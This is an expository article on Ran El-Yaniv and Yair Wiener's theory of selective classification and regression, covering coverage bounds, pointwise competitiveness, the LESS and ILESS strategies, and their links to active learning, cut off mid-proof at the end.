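# Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener on agnostic selective classification and pointwise competitiveness

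## Classifiers that may abstain, and the aim of matching the best hypothesis

Selective classification, also called classification with a reject option, is a form of machine learning in which a classifier may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, for instance marking every patient record "ill" or "healthy". A selective classifier may output "I don't know" for some records, which then go to a doctor or a further test, to make fewer mistakes on the rest. The idea dates from the 1950s. Most later work added a reject option to an existing method, usually a cut-off on its confidence, and proved little about the errors that would remain.

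Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out to supply the missing theory. El-Yaniv is a professor of computer science at the Technion in Haifa, where Wiener completed his doctorate under him in 2013. Their central result is that a classifier allowed to abstain can, with high probability, give the same answer as the best classifier in its class on every input it answers, even though the labels are noisy and the best classifier is unknown.

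### Coverage and selective risk

The learner starts with m training examples, each an input x with a label y of +1 or −1, drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution P. It chooses a rule from a hypothesis class F, a fixed set of prediction rules such as all linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or, with more features, a plane. A rule f has a true error R(f), the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from P, and a training error R̂(f), the share of the m examples that it mislabels. The rule in F with the lowest true error is the best hypothesis, f*, and the rule with the lowest training error is the empirical risk minimizer (ERM), f̂. The learner can in principle find f̂, but it cannot identify f* because a finite sample gives only an estimate of true error.

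In a rich class, some rule will fit the sample well by luck, so f̂ may be much worse than f*. The standard measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d, which is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, it is 3.

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). Here f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function, with g(x) = 1 where the classifier answers and g(x) = 0 where it abstains. Two quantities describe its performance. Coverage is the probability that it answers:

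Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

The loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk is 0.05. Neither number is useful without the other, since a classifier that abstains on almost every input can have almost any selective risk. The important question is how much coverage a learner must give up for a given reduction in risk.

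### Never wrong, when the labels are clean

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, began at one extreme of this trade-off, where a classifier must never err when it answers. They assumed the realizable setting, in which some rule in F is always right, and asked how much such a classifier can cover.

Their strategy collects every rule in F that labels the whole training sample correctly, answers where all of these rules agree, and abstains elsewhere. For any set G of rules, the disagreement set DIS(G) contains the inputs on which at least two rules in G differ, so the strategy abstains on the disagreement set of the collected rules. The best hypothesis f* makes no mistakes, so it fits the sample and is one of the collected rules. When these rules all agree, they therefore give f*'s answer, which is correct. The selective risk is zero whatever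 the sample, and only the coverage depends on which sample is drawn.

As a test case, take threshold rules on the interval [0, 1], each of which labels x positive if x ≥ t and negative otherwise. Suppose the sample has negative points at 0.12, 0.31 and 0.44 and positive points at 0.52, 0.70 and 0.93. A rule fits this sample without error if and only if its cut-off t is above 0.44 and at most 0.52. All such rules label everything up to 0.44 negative and everything from 0.52 upwards positive, so they differ only between those two points. The classifier therefore abstains only in the gap between the nearest oppositely labelled points, and its coverage is 92% if inputs are uniform on the interval.

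The gap shrinks quickly as the number of examples, m, grows. It extends more than s to the right of the true cut-off t* only if none of the m points fell in that stretch. This has probability (1 − s)^m, and the same holds on the left. Integrating over s and adding the two sides gives an expected gap below 2/(m + 1). With 999 examples, the classifier rejects less than 0.2% of inputs on average and is never wrong on the others.

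El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a similar guarantee for every finite class. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

Φ(f, g) ≥ 1 − (1/m) · (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

where |F| is the number of rules (or the number of possible inputs, if that is smaller). To see why, take any subset of F whose members agree on less than a share 1 − ε of the inputs. All its members can fit the sample only if every training point happened to land where they agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| subsets, and adding up their probabilities gives the bound.

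This bound on rejection is much larger than the matching bound on error in ordinary learning, which contains ln|F| in place of |F|. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, an ordinary learner that fits the sample errs on at most 0.1% of inputs, while the selective one may have to reject 7% to be sure of never erring. The dependence on |F| is real. El-Yaniv and Wiener considered n rules, each positive at its own single point and negative everywhere else. A negative example then eliminates just one rule, so the learner must see a large part of the n points before the remaining rules agree on many of them. No cleverer strategy can do better, because a classifier that answers an input on which two remaining rules differ might be wrong, since either rule could be the true one.

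The idea of answering only on unanimity is older than this work. El-Yaniv and Wiener wrote that perfect learning "was never considered" before, but Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, had already defined a learner that must never misclassify and must, with high probability, output "I don't know" only rarely. Their learner lists all formulas consistent with the examples and answers when they all agree. They used it on finite lists of simple formulas, as a building block for teaching a complicated concept in stages. The 2010 paper added a proof that no perfect strategy covers more, and an account of infinite classes.

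For infinite classes the outcome turns on the distribution of inputs. Linear classifiers show both extremes. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds) in a space with k features, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rejected share is at most of order

(log m)^(k²) / (m · δ^((k+3)/2))

For fixed k, this bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/m, because only training points on the outer edge of each class restrict which lines still fit, and the number of such points grows no faster than a power of log m. With ten features, however, the exponent on the logarithm is 100, so the bound is too loose to be informative for any sample one could collect.

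In the bad case, the inputs lie on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, one positive and one negative. Because of the bulge, a straight line can cut off the piece of an arc between any two neighbouring training points without touching a training point. So for every new input on the arcs, rules consistent with the training data disagree about the label. Coverage is exactly zero for every finite sample, although the VC dimension is only 3 and the labels contain no noise.

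For users who can tolerate a few mistakes, El-Yaniv and Wiener also let the classifier answer inputs in the disagreement set with probability α. All mistakes fall in that set, so the selective risk becomes αR(f)/Φ(f, g). Raising α from 0 to 1 moves from perfect classification to ordinary learning with full coverage.

### What noise changes

This argument fails when labels are noisy. If the label at 0.31 in the threshold sample is changed to positive and the label at 0.44 stays negative, no threshold fits all six points. The collection of consistent rules is then empty, so agreement among them means nothing. A larger sample makes this worse because it contains more wrong labels.

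A better way of collecting rules would not make perfect learning possible either. If every label is wrong with probability 0.1, whatever the input, then f* errs 10% of the time on any region, and every other rule errs at least that often. This is the agnostic setting, where the learner assumes nothing about whether some rule in F is always right. The 2010 paper ends with the question of what could replace perfect learning there.

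El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, gave an answer the following year. They called a selective classifier "weakly optimal" if, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

R(f, g) ≤ R(f*, g)

The same g appears on both sides, so f and f* are compared only on the region that f answers. They chose the word "weakly" because a stronger requirement is possible. Although f* is the best rule over all inputs, another rule in F may do better on the answered region.

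Weak optimality concerns average error, so a classifier could satisfy it while disagreeing with f* on many inputs, as long as f*'s mistakes on some inputs offset the classifier's extra mistakes on others. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, replaced weak optimality with a stricter definition. A selective classifier is pointwise-competitive if f(x) = f*(x) for every x with g(x) > 0. The two classifiers then have equal risk on those inputs because they make the same mistakes.

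The change was mostly one of definition. The 2011 strategy answers only where all rules with nearly the lowest training error agree, and its proof establishes R(f, g) = R(f*, g) by showing that f̂ and f* coincide at each answered input. The strategy therefore had the stricter property four years before the definition appeared. In regression, predictions are real numbers and exact agreement is too strict a requirement, so in *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* (2012), El-Yaniv and Wiener required only that predictions be within ε of f*'s.

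### Matching the best hypothesis is not the same as being right

The true error of f̂ has three parts:

R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(f*)] + [R(f*) − R_Bayes] + R_Bayes

R_Bayes is the lowest error that any rule could reach, inside or outside F, and comes from noise in the labels. The middle term, the approximation error, arises because F may contain no rule that good. The first term, the estimation error, comes from using a finite sample to choose a rule, and is the only part that abstention removes here. In *Theoretical Foundations of Selective Prediction*, a seminar on his thesis, Wiener (2013) described the strategies as ensuring zero estimation error over the accepted inputs. Wiener and El-Yaniv later concluded that a pointwise-competitive classifier cannot overfit, however expressive the class, but cautioned that without a bound on coverage it may abstain on every input.

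The other two parts can be large. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the correct label is positive between 0.4 and 0.8 and negative elsewhere, and noise flips each label with probability 0.1. A threshold rule cannot represent this interval. The best one, f*, has its cut-off at 0.4, so it labels everything above 0.8 positive and is wrong there 90% of the time. Its error is 0.26, of which 0.10 is label noise and 0.16 is approximation error. With a large sample, every threshold rule with nearly minimal training error has its cut-off near 0.4. These rules agree on the inputs above 0.8, so the selective classifier gives the same answer as f* there and is usually wrong. It rejects only a thin strip around 0.4, where f* is right 90% of the time. The classifier still matches f* wherever it answers, as guaranteed, but if the strip runs from 0.37 to 0.43, its selective risk is 0.27, slightly higher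 than the error of f* without abstention.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) raised a version of this objection in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They compared selective classifiers with an ideal ordering that accepts all of a classifier's correct predictions before any wrong one, so that a classifier with 74% accuracy could answer 74% of inputs without a mistake. They noted that the best rule in the class may fall well below that ideal, and that the agnostic theory does not identify why. Their analysis divides the shortfall into label noise, the limits of the class, sampling error, ranking error (the loss from accepting the wrong inputs first), and a last term for imperfect optimization and changes in the data. The threshold example has a large ranking error because unanimity among near-best rules is evidence about f*, not about the true labels.

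### Other reasons to abstain

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the optimum rejection rule for a recognition system whose underlying probabilities are fully known. In the version that *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* attributes to him, the classifier abstains when the expected loss on an input exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting it. Chow's rule thus rejects inputs whose labels are ambiguous, and would do so even with unlimited data. A pointwise-competitive classifier instead abstains when the sample is not enough to determine the prediction of f*, and it may well label an input for which both labels are equally likely.

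Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer's conformal prediction framework may assign several labels to one input, which can be read as an abstention. Wiener and El-Yaniv pointed out that its guarantee covers the error rate averaged over all possible samples and test points, so it cannot ensure agreement with f* at each answered input.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents the most closely related framework. It requires accurate answers and a bounded number of "I don't know"s when the target rule lies in the class and an adversary picks the inputs. One of its basic algorithms also answers only when all rules consistent with the data so far agree, but the adversary makes the task far harder. With thresholds on [0, 1], it can place every new input inside the interval where the threshold could still lie and force the algorithm to abstain forever, whereas random inputs rarely land there.

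## What is proved for noisy classification

With noisy labels, usually no rule fits the whole sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener's low-error selective strategy (LESS) therefore starts with the ERM f̂, the rule in F with the lowest training error. It then forms a low-error set of all rules in F whose training error exceeds that of f̂ by at most a chosen margin, the radius. LESS gives an input f̂'s label if all rules in the set agree on that input, and otherwise abstains.

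Too small a radius could leave f* out of the set, and agreement among the other rules would then mean nothing. Too large a radius lets in poor rules, which disagree with f* on many inputs. Wiener and El-Yaniv set the radius to twice the following quantity σ, with δ/4 in place of δ:

σ(m, δ, d) = 2 · √(C/m), where C = 2d · ln(2em/d) + ln(2/δ)

Here e is about 2.718. The 2011 version of σ is slightly larger. This σ comes from a standard theorem that bounds the gap between training error and true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in F has a true error at most σ above its training error. The bound in the other direction, with training error at most σ above true error, also holds for every rule in F with probability at least 1 − δ.

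### Why the low-error set contains f*

Write σ for σ(m, δ/4, d). The proof needs three inequalities:

R̂(f*) ≤ R(f*) + σ

R(f*) ≤ R(f̂)

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + σ

The first and third inequalities come from the theorem, and each fails with probability at most δ/4. The second holds because f* has the lowest true error in the class. Together they give R̂(f*) ≤ R̂(f̂) + 2σ, which is the condition for membership in the low-error set. So the set contains f* with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The set also contains f̂, so when f* is in it, f̂ and f* give the same answer wherever all members agree.

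This argument allows any kind of noise and does not require F to suit the problem. Chance enters only through the draw of the training sample. If f* is in the low-error set, LESS agrees with f* at every input it answers, however rare. If the labels are fair coin flips, for example, every rule has a true error of ½, and with high probability the low-error set is all of F. LESS then keeps its guarantee by abstaining wherever any two rules in F differ.

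### How much LESS rejects

Wiener and El-Yaniv bounded the rejected share by showing that rules in the low-error set make nearly the same predictions as f*, and so can disagree only on a small part of the input space.

They first used training error to bound the true error of the rules in the set. Each rule's training error is at most 2σ above that of f̂, and so at most 2σ above that of f*. Converting to true error adds at most σ for each of the two rules being compared, so every rule in the set has a true error at most 4σ above R(f*).

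Similar error does not imply similar predictions, however, since two rules can make equally many mistakes on different inputs. Here the proof needs an assumption, the Bernstein condition. Let Z be the loss of f minus the loss of f* on a random example. The condition requires constants β1 ≥ 1 and 0 < β2 ≤ 1 such that, for every f in F,

E[Z²] ≤ β1 · (E[Z])^β2

With two labels, Z² equals 1 exactly when f and f* give different answers, and E[Z] is R(f) − R(f*). Under the condition, the share of inputs on which f and f* differ is therefore at most β1 · (R(f) − R(f*))^β2. When β2 = 1, this share is at most proportional to the extra error, but when β2 is smaller, f may have almost the same error as f* and still differ from it on many inputs.

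The last step uses the disagreement coefficient θ, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007 to analyse active learning. Let B(f*, r) be the set of rules that differ from f* on at most a share r of inputs. Then

θ(r0) = the supremum, over r > r0, of Pr{DIS(B(f*, r))} / r

If θ is 2, rules that each differ from f* on 1% of inputs can together disagree on at most 2% of inputs. The coefficient can be far larger, as it is for large n in the earlier class of n rules that are each positive at a single point, with all n points equally likely. Each rule other than f* differs from it at only two points, but together the rules disagree at all n points, so θ is n/2.

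Combining the three steps gives the coverage bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, LESS is pointwise-competitive and

Φ(f, g) ≥ 1 − β1 · (4σ)^β2 · θ

with θ taken at r0 = (2σ(m, δ/4, d))^β2. Apart from a logarithm, σ shrinks like 1/√m. If θ stays bounded, halving the bound on rejection therefore takes about four times as much data when β2 = 1, and about sixteen times as much when β2 = ½. In the noise-free setting, by contrast, the rejected share can shrink almost as fast as 1/m.

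For many classes and distributions, θ(r0) grows without limit as r0 approaches zero. The bound remains useful if the growth is slow, for instance like a power of log(1/r0). Wiener and El-Yaniv proved such growth, and hence rejection that shrinks like a power of 1/m up to logarithms, in two cases: linear classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussians, and axis-aligned rectangles when the features are independent with continuous distributions and the rectangle has at least some fixed probability. Their proof uses the fact that θ depends on f* and the distribution of inputs, but not on the labels. They could therefore treat the data as if f* had labelled it and apply results from the noise-free theory. Those results bound the smallest number of training examples that rule out every rule the full sample rules out. If this number is small, θ grows slowly. For linear classifiers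 with k features, it is, with probability 95%, at most a constant times (log m)^(k−1). For rectangles, the bound does not grow with m. In both cases, the coverage result still requires the Bernstein condition.

### A threshold with 10% label noise

Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the correct label is positive from ½ upwards, and noise flips each label with probability 0.1. If F contains all threshold rules, f* has its cut-off at ½ and an error of 0.1. A rule with its cut-off a distance s away differs from f* on a share s of inputs. On those inputs it is wrong 90% of the time and f* is wrong 10% of the time, so its error is higher by 0.8s. The share of differing inputs is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the extra error, so β1 = 1.25 and β2 = 1. The rules within r of f* have cut-offs between ½ − r and ½ + r and disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so θ = 2.

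The bound on the rejected share is then 1.25 × 4σ × 2 = 10σ. With d = 1 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds 100% at m = 10,000 examples, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to about 35% at 100,000 examples and 12% at a million.

LESS would reject about half as much as the bound permits. With samples this large, differences in training error are nearly the same as differences in true error, so the low-error set contains the cut-offs for which 0.8s is at most 2σ, which span a strip about 5σ wide. The bound is twice as large because it allows for a further 2σ of sampling error.

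The labels are equally noisy inside and outside this strip, so when LESS answers, its answer still differs from the label 10% of the time.

### Doing without the Bernstein condition

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, objected to the Bernstein condition because it requires an essentially unique f*, which they considered unlikely in noisy problems. If two rules tie for the lowest error but differ on some share of inputs, E[Z] is zero while E[Z²] is not, so no constants can satisfy the inequality. They also noted that little is known about when the condition holds. Standard assumptions on the noise guarantee it only if F contains the ideal (Bayes) classifier, which is itself a strong assumption.

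A small change to a problem can determine whether the condition holds. In the earlier example with threshold rules and a positive interval from 0.4 to 0.8, the condition holds with β1 = 3.75 and β2 = 1, even though the ideal classifier lies outside the class. If the interval ends at 0.7 instead, the condition fails because the threshold at 0.4 and the rule that labels everything negative both have an error of 0.34 but differ on 60% of inputs.

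Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved strategy, ILESS, also answers only where the low-error set is unanimous, but it has a smaller radius. It uses the fact that the training error of an accurate rule fluctuates less than that of a rule that errs half the time. With A = 4d · ln(16me/(dδ)), the radius is at most

6A/m + 3√(A · R(f*)/m)

The learner computes the radius from the training error of f̂, without needing R(f*). When f* makes almost no mistakes, this radius shrinks like 1/m up to logarithmic factors, while the radius in LESS shrinks like 1/√m.

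Their bound on rejection replaces the Bernstein condition with a simple observation. Where two rules give different answers, one of them must be wrong, so f and f* differ on a share of at most R(f) + R(f*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejected share is then at most

θ(R0) · R0, where R0 = 2R(f*) + 11A/m + 6√(A · R(f*)/m)

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv described this as a fast rate "without any assumptions". That is true of the noise, but the bound is informative only if θ is moderate and f* has a low error. In the threshold example R(f*) is 0.1, so R0 stays above 0.2 and the bound above 40% for any sample size, although the rule itself rejects less and less:

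| Training examples | LESS, bound on rejection | LESS, approximate rejection | ILESS, bound on rejection | ILESS, approximate rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 52% | 84% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 35% | 18% | 52% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% | 6% | 44% | 1.5% |

The floor of 40% comes only from the final step of the proof. Before that step, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv had already shown that the true error of every rule in the ILESS set exceeds that of f* by at most 11A/m + 6√(A · R(f*)/m). Applying the Bernstein condition at that point, which is valid in this case, gives a bound of 4.5% with a million examples.

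In other problems, abstention has a floor that more data cannot remove. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv considered a class of two rules on [0, 1], with uniform inputs and every label negative. One rule is positive below ε and the other above 1 − ε, so each has an error of ε and they tie for best. A classifier that must match the best hypothesis has to abstain at both ends of the interval, which together hold 2ε of the inputs, or twice R(f*). Requiring agreement with only one of the best rules would not help, because no finite sample can establish whether the two are exactly tied or one is slightly better.

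### The link to active learning

In active learning, the learner sees unlabelled inputs and chooses which labels to request. A selective classifier can make this choice by requesting a label when it abstains and otherwise using its own prediction as the label. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv built Active-ILESS on this principle. It processes a stream of inputs and recomputes its low-error set each time the number of inputs doubles. Its predictions may differ from the true labels, but as long as the set contains f*, they match f*'s predictions, so f* remains the best rule on the altered data.

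They proved that three properties are equivalent. Up to logarithmic factors, these are:

- A pointwise-competitive learner rejects at most a share R(f*) + d/m of inputs.
- The disagreement coefficient θ(r) grows no faster than a power of log(1/r).
- Active-ILESS buys at most m · R(f*) + d labels among m inputs.

The first and third must hold for every labelling under which f* stays best. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed in 2012 how a quickly falling rejection rate leads to label savings when there is no noise.

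If θ grows slowly, the ILESS bound implies that the rejection rate falls quickly. Active-ILESS then requests few labels, because it requests one only where the classifiers in its current set disagree. The proof of the converse uses the last half of the stream, during which the set does not change. Every input there has the same probability of triggering a request, and this probability equals the share of inputs that a selective classifier built from that set rejects. If Active-ILESS requests few labels, that share must be small.

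The step from rejection to θ applies to any pointwise-competitive learner. Suppose f* labels all the data without noise, and some hypothesis f′ disagrees with f* on an input x but differs from it on at most a share 1/m of inputs. With probability of about 37% or more, none of m random training points falls where f* and f′ differ, so f′ could have labelled the same sample. A learner that must match the best hypothesis, whether that is f* or f′, then has to abstain on x. So if the rejected share shrinks like 1/m, the disagreement set of the hypotheses within 1/m of f* must shrink equally fast. θ measures the ratio of that set's size to 1/m. Therefore, if any pointwise-competitive learner achieves fast rejection, ILESS does too.

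The literature calls these label savings exponential, which is accurate when R(f*) is zero. With noise, bringing the error within a small ε of R(f*) takes on the order of R(f*)/ε² examples, and Active-ILESS requests labels for on the order of R(f*)²/ε² of them. If f* errs 10% of the time, Active-ILESS therefore needs about a tenth as many labels, ignoring θ and logarithmic factors.

Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) removed the disagreement coefficient from the leading term of this label complexity. Its algorithm needs fewer labels than passive learning, to leading order, by a factor proportional to R(f*), for every class with a noisy best hypothesis. A large θ therefore limits label savings only for learners that request labels wherever near-best rules disagree. It still limits pointwise-competitive classification, because the argument about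 x and f′ holds for any pointwise-competitive learner.

### Relaxing unanimity

LESS abstains if even one rule disagrees with the others, so Wiener and El-Yaniv asked whether a strong majority could replace unanimity. It cannot if the classifier must match f* everywhere it answers. Suppose f* differs from all the other rules at one input of tiny probability, and the others agree with each other there. The sample almost certainly does not contain this input, so the data give no reason to prefer f*, and even a 999-to-1 majority gives the wrong answer. The average error hardly changes, however, so the example counts against majority voting only for users who need agreement with f* at every input.

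Chaudhuri and Zhang, in *Improved Algorithms for Confidence-Rated Prediction with Error Guarantees*, let the classifier contradict f* on a small share of inputs. Given a batch of unlabelled inputs, their algorithm chooses the probabilities of answering "positive", answering "negative" and abstaining on each one. A linear program maximizes coverage, with the constraint that the answers may contradict each rule in a given set on at most a fixed share of the batch. In the noise-free case, the set contains all consistent rules, and no predictor with the same error guarantee has higher coverage. For noisy data, they used the low-error set of 2011, which contains f* with high probability, so the same limit then applies to disagreement with f*.

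The gain depends on the class. For thresholds, a budget of 1% adds about 2% of coverage, because the classifier can answer "negative" on the leftmost 1% of the disputed strip and "positive" on the rightmost 1%, and any threshold contradicts at most one of these answers. If the class instead consists of 1,000 rules, each positive at only one of 1,000 equally likely points, a budget of 0.1% lets the classifier answer "negative" everywhere, even before seeing any labels. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, used such a predictor to decide which labels to request. According to Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, the quantity that replaces θ in Zhang and Chaudhuri's analysis is never larger than θ, up to constants, and can be smaller by a factor of √k for linear classifiers with k features.

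Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, gave up agreement with f* altogether. They called pointwise competitiveness "quite restrictive" and not always desirable, especially where f* itself differs from the ideal classifier. In their framework a mistake costs 1 and an abstention ½ − p, for instance 0.49, and the learner's total cost should exceed R(f*) by at most ε. They proved that a number of labels of order

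(d · θ(ε/p) / p²) · log²(d/(pεδ))

is enough for any distribution. If θ is bounded, the dependence on ε is only logarithmic, whereas without abstention it can be of order 1/ε². The price is the factor 1/p², which is 10,000 when an abstention costs 0.49.

Their mid-point algorithm pairs f̂ with one other low-error rule at a time, answers where the two agree, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss on the sample. It needs only two rules to agree, not all the low-error rules. Where two rules of nearly equal error disagree, they are wrong about half the time on average, so abstaining at a loss of 0.49 is slightly better than following either. In Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's two-rule example, abstaining on both ends gives a loss of 0.98ε, less than the error ε of either best rule. The tie that forces a pointwise-competitive classifier to reject makes abstention preferable here. If near-best rules seldom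 disagree and θ is moderate, the disputed region is small and needs few labels.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to treatment decisions, where the data show each patient's outcome under only one treatment. Its algorithm keeps the near-optimal policies, makes each abstain where it disagrees with the best-scoring one, and uses fresh data to select among the modified policies. If the reward for abstaining is slightly higher than that of a random choice of treatment, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of patients. Without that bonus, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√n.

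Two papers return to the assumption that labels are correct, but let an adversary insert inputs among the random ones. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any class of finite VC dimension, a learner that does not know the input distribution can keep mistakes and needless abstentions to a vanishing share of all rounds, provided the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that, even for some classes of VC dimension 1, the expected total of mistakes and needless abstentions over T rounds is at least of order √T for any such learner.

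## What is proved for least-squares regression

In regression the labels are numbers, such as house prices, and the loss is the squared difference (f(x) − y)². Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a learner that answered only where all low-error lines agree would reject almost everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore let the user set a tolerance ε. A selective regressor (f, g) is ε-pointwise optimal if

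|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ε for every x with g(x) = 1

Here f* is the regressor in F with the lowest expected squared error. With a tolerance of €5,000, every price the selective regressor gives is within €5,000 of f*'s price, though a house may sell for a very different price.

The 2012 strategy resembles LESS. It forms a low-error set G of all regressors in F whose training error is at most σ² times that of the ERM f̂. It answers f̂(x) if every member of G predicts within ε of f̂(x), and otherwise abstains. The factor σ = σ(m, δ/4, F) is a multiplicative risk bound: with probability at least 1 − δ/4, every f in F satisfies R(f) ≤ σ · R̂(f), and the reverse inequality R̂(f) ≤ σ · R(f) holds with the same probability. The proof that G contains f* is again a short chain:

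R̂(f*) ≤ σ · R(f*) ≤ σ · R(f̂) ≤ σ² · R̂(f̂)

So f* is in G with probability at least 1 − δ/2, and when it is, f* lies within ε of f̂ wherever all of G does. Ratios suit squared loss better than differences because squared loss has no natural scale. Switching from euros to cents multiplies every squared error by 10,000 but leaves the ratios unchanged.

### What convexity does

To bound the rejected share, El-Yaniv and Wiener again had to show that regressors with nearly the lowest error make nearly the same predictions as f*. This step needed the Bernstein condition in classification, but in regression it follows if F is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two regressors in F is also in F. This holds for linear regressors but not for classifiers with outputs of +1 and −1, since the average of two such classifiers can output 0.

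Suppose F is convex and f is any member. Moving a small step from f* towards f stays inside F, so it cannot lower the true error. This implies

E[(f*(X) − Y)(f(X) − f*(X))] ≥ 0

Expanding the squares gives

R(f) − R(f*) = E[(f(X) − f*(X))²] + 2 · E[(f*(X) − Y)(f(X) − f*(X))]

The last term is never negative, so the mean squared distance between f and f* is at most the extra error of f.

Without convexity, two predictors can tie for the lowest error and still be far apart. Suppose F contains only the constant predictions −1 and +1, and the labels average 0. Both predictions have the same expected squared error, yet they differ by 2 on every input. This kind of tie also violates the Bernstein condition in classification. If F also contains every constant in between, the best prediction is 0, and predicting a instead increases the expected squared error by exactly a².

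The Bernstein condition holds in this setting if labels and predictions lie between −b and b. The difference in loss between f and f* is then at most 4b times the difference in their predictions, which gives E[Z²] ≤ 16b² · E[Z]. *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem* (2013) describes this check as standard for convex classes under squared loss. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, point out that the condition often restricts the theory to convex classes and to learners that choose their answer from the class. The 2012 strategy meets both requirements, and its proof uses the distance inequality directly, so this step does not need bounded labels.

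### The coverage bound

El-Yaniv and Wiener adapted Hanneke's disagreement coefficient to real-valued predictions. The ε-disagreement set DIS_ε(G) contains the inputs on which two members of G differ by at least ε. Let B(f*, r) be the set of regressors whose root-mean-square distance from f* is at most r. Then

θ_ε = the supremum, over r > 0, of Pr{DIS_ε(B(f*, r))} / r

With probability at least 1 − δ, the strategy is ε-pointwise optimal and

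Φ(f, g) ≥ 1 − θ_ε · √((σ² − 1) · (R(f*) + σ · R̂(f̂)))

The expression under the root bounds the extra error of every regressor in G, so its root bounds each regressor's distance from f*. The term θ_ε then converts that distance into a share of inputs. If θ_ε is finite, coverage approaches 1 as σ approaches 1.

El-Yaniv and Wiener gave no values for θ_ε, but for linear regression with k coefficients it is at most 2√k/ε for any input distribution with finite second moments. Let M be the matrix E[XᵀX], where X is a random input written as a row, and assume that M is invertible. Two regressors in B(f*, r) can differ at x by at most 2r√(xM⁻¹xᵀ). The average of xM⁻¹xᵀ over inputs is k, so by Markov's inequality the share of inputs at which two regressors in the ball can differ by ε or more is at most 4kr²/ε². The share is also at most 1, so dividing it by r gives at most the smaller of 1/r and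 4kr/ε². This bound is largest at r = ε/(2√k), where both terms equal 2√k/ε.

The theorem's bound on rejection is looser than it needs to be. If σ² − 1 shrinks like 1/√m, the bound shrinks only like m^(−1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as much data. Using the share 4kr²/ε² directly gives a bound that shrinks like 1/√m. With two coefficients, errors of variance 1, ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.001, the theorem bounds rejection at 36% and the direct calculation bounds it at 13%.

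### What the risk bound presupposes

All of these results require a σ that is valid for the whole class, and such a σ may not exist when the squared loss is unbounded. Suppose the label is 0 except for one case in a million, when it is a million. The regressor that always predicts 0 has a true error of a million, but its training error is zero on 99.9% of samples of 1,000 examples. No finite σ can account for that difference. A finite σ also doesn't exist if a linear regressor has enough coefficients to fit noisy training data perfectly, since its training error is then zero and its true error is not.

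El-Yaniv and Wiener relied on existing results for σ and referred readers to Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. In *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013) wrote that the proofs of bounds for unbounded losses in two of Vapnik's books "seem to be incorrect". They gave complete proofs, assuming that some moment of the loss is bounded. In the simplest case, the true error exceeds the training error by at most η · √E[ℓ²], where η shrinks like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, if the class is not too rich.

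This becomes a multiplicative bound if a single constant τ satisfies √E[ℓ²] ≤ τ · E[ℓ] for every f in F. Then R(f) ≤ R̂(f)/(1 − τη) whenever τη is below 1. Because ℓ is the squared prediction error, the condition involves the error's fourth moment. Normally distributed errors with mean zero satisfy it with τ = √3, but heavy-tailed errors may have no finite fourth moment. The reverse inequality is easier to establish because the proof uses it only for f*.

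### Two constrained fits decide each input

G usually contains infinitely many regressors, so the learner cannot check them one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that two fits are enough for each x. The learner finds the regressor with the lowest training error among those that predict exactly f̂(x) + ε at x, then does the same for f̂(x) − ε. It abstains if either regressor has a training error of at most σ² · R̂(f̂).

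One direction is immediate, since a constrained fit that meets this limit belongs to G and differs from f̂ by ε at x. For the other, suppose some f in G predicts a more than f̂ at x, where a ≥ ε. The mixture

f′ = (1 − ε/a) · f̂ + (ε/a) · f

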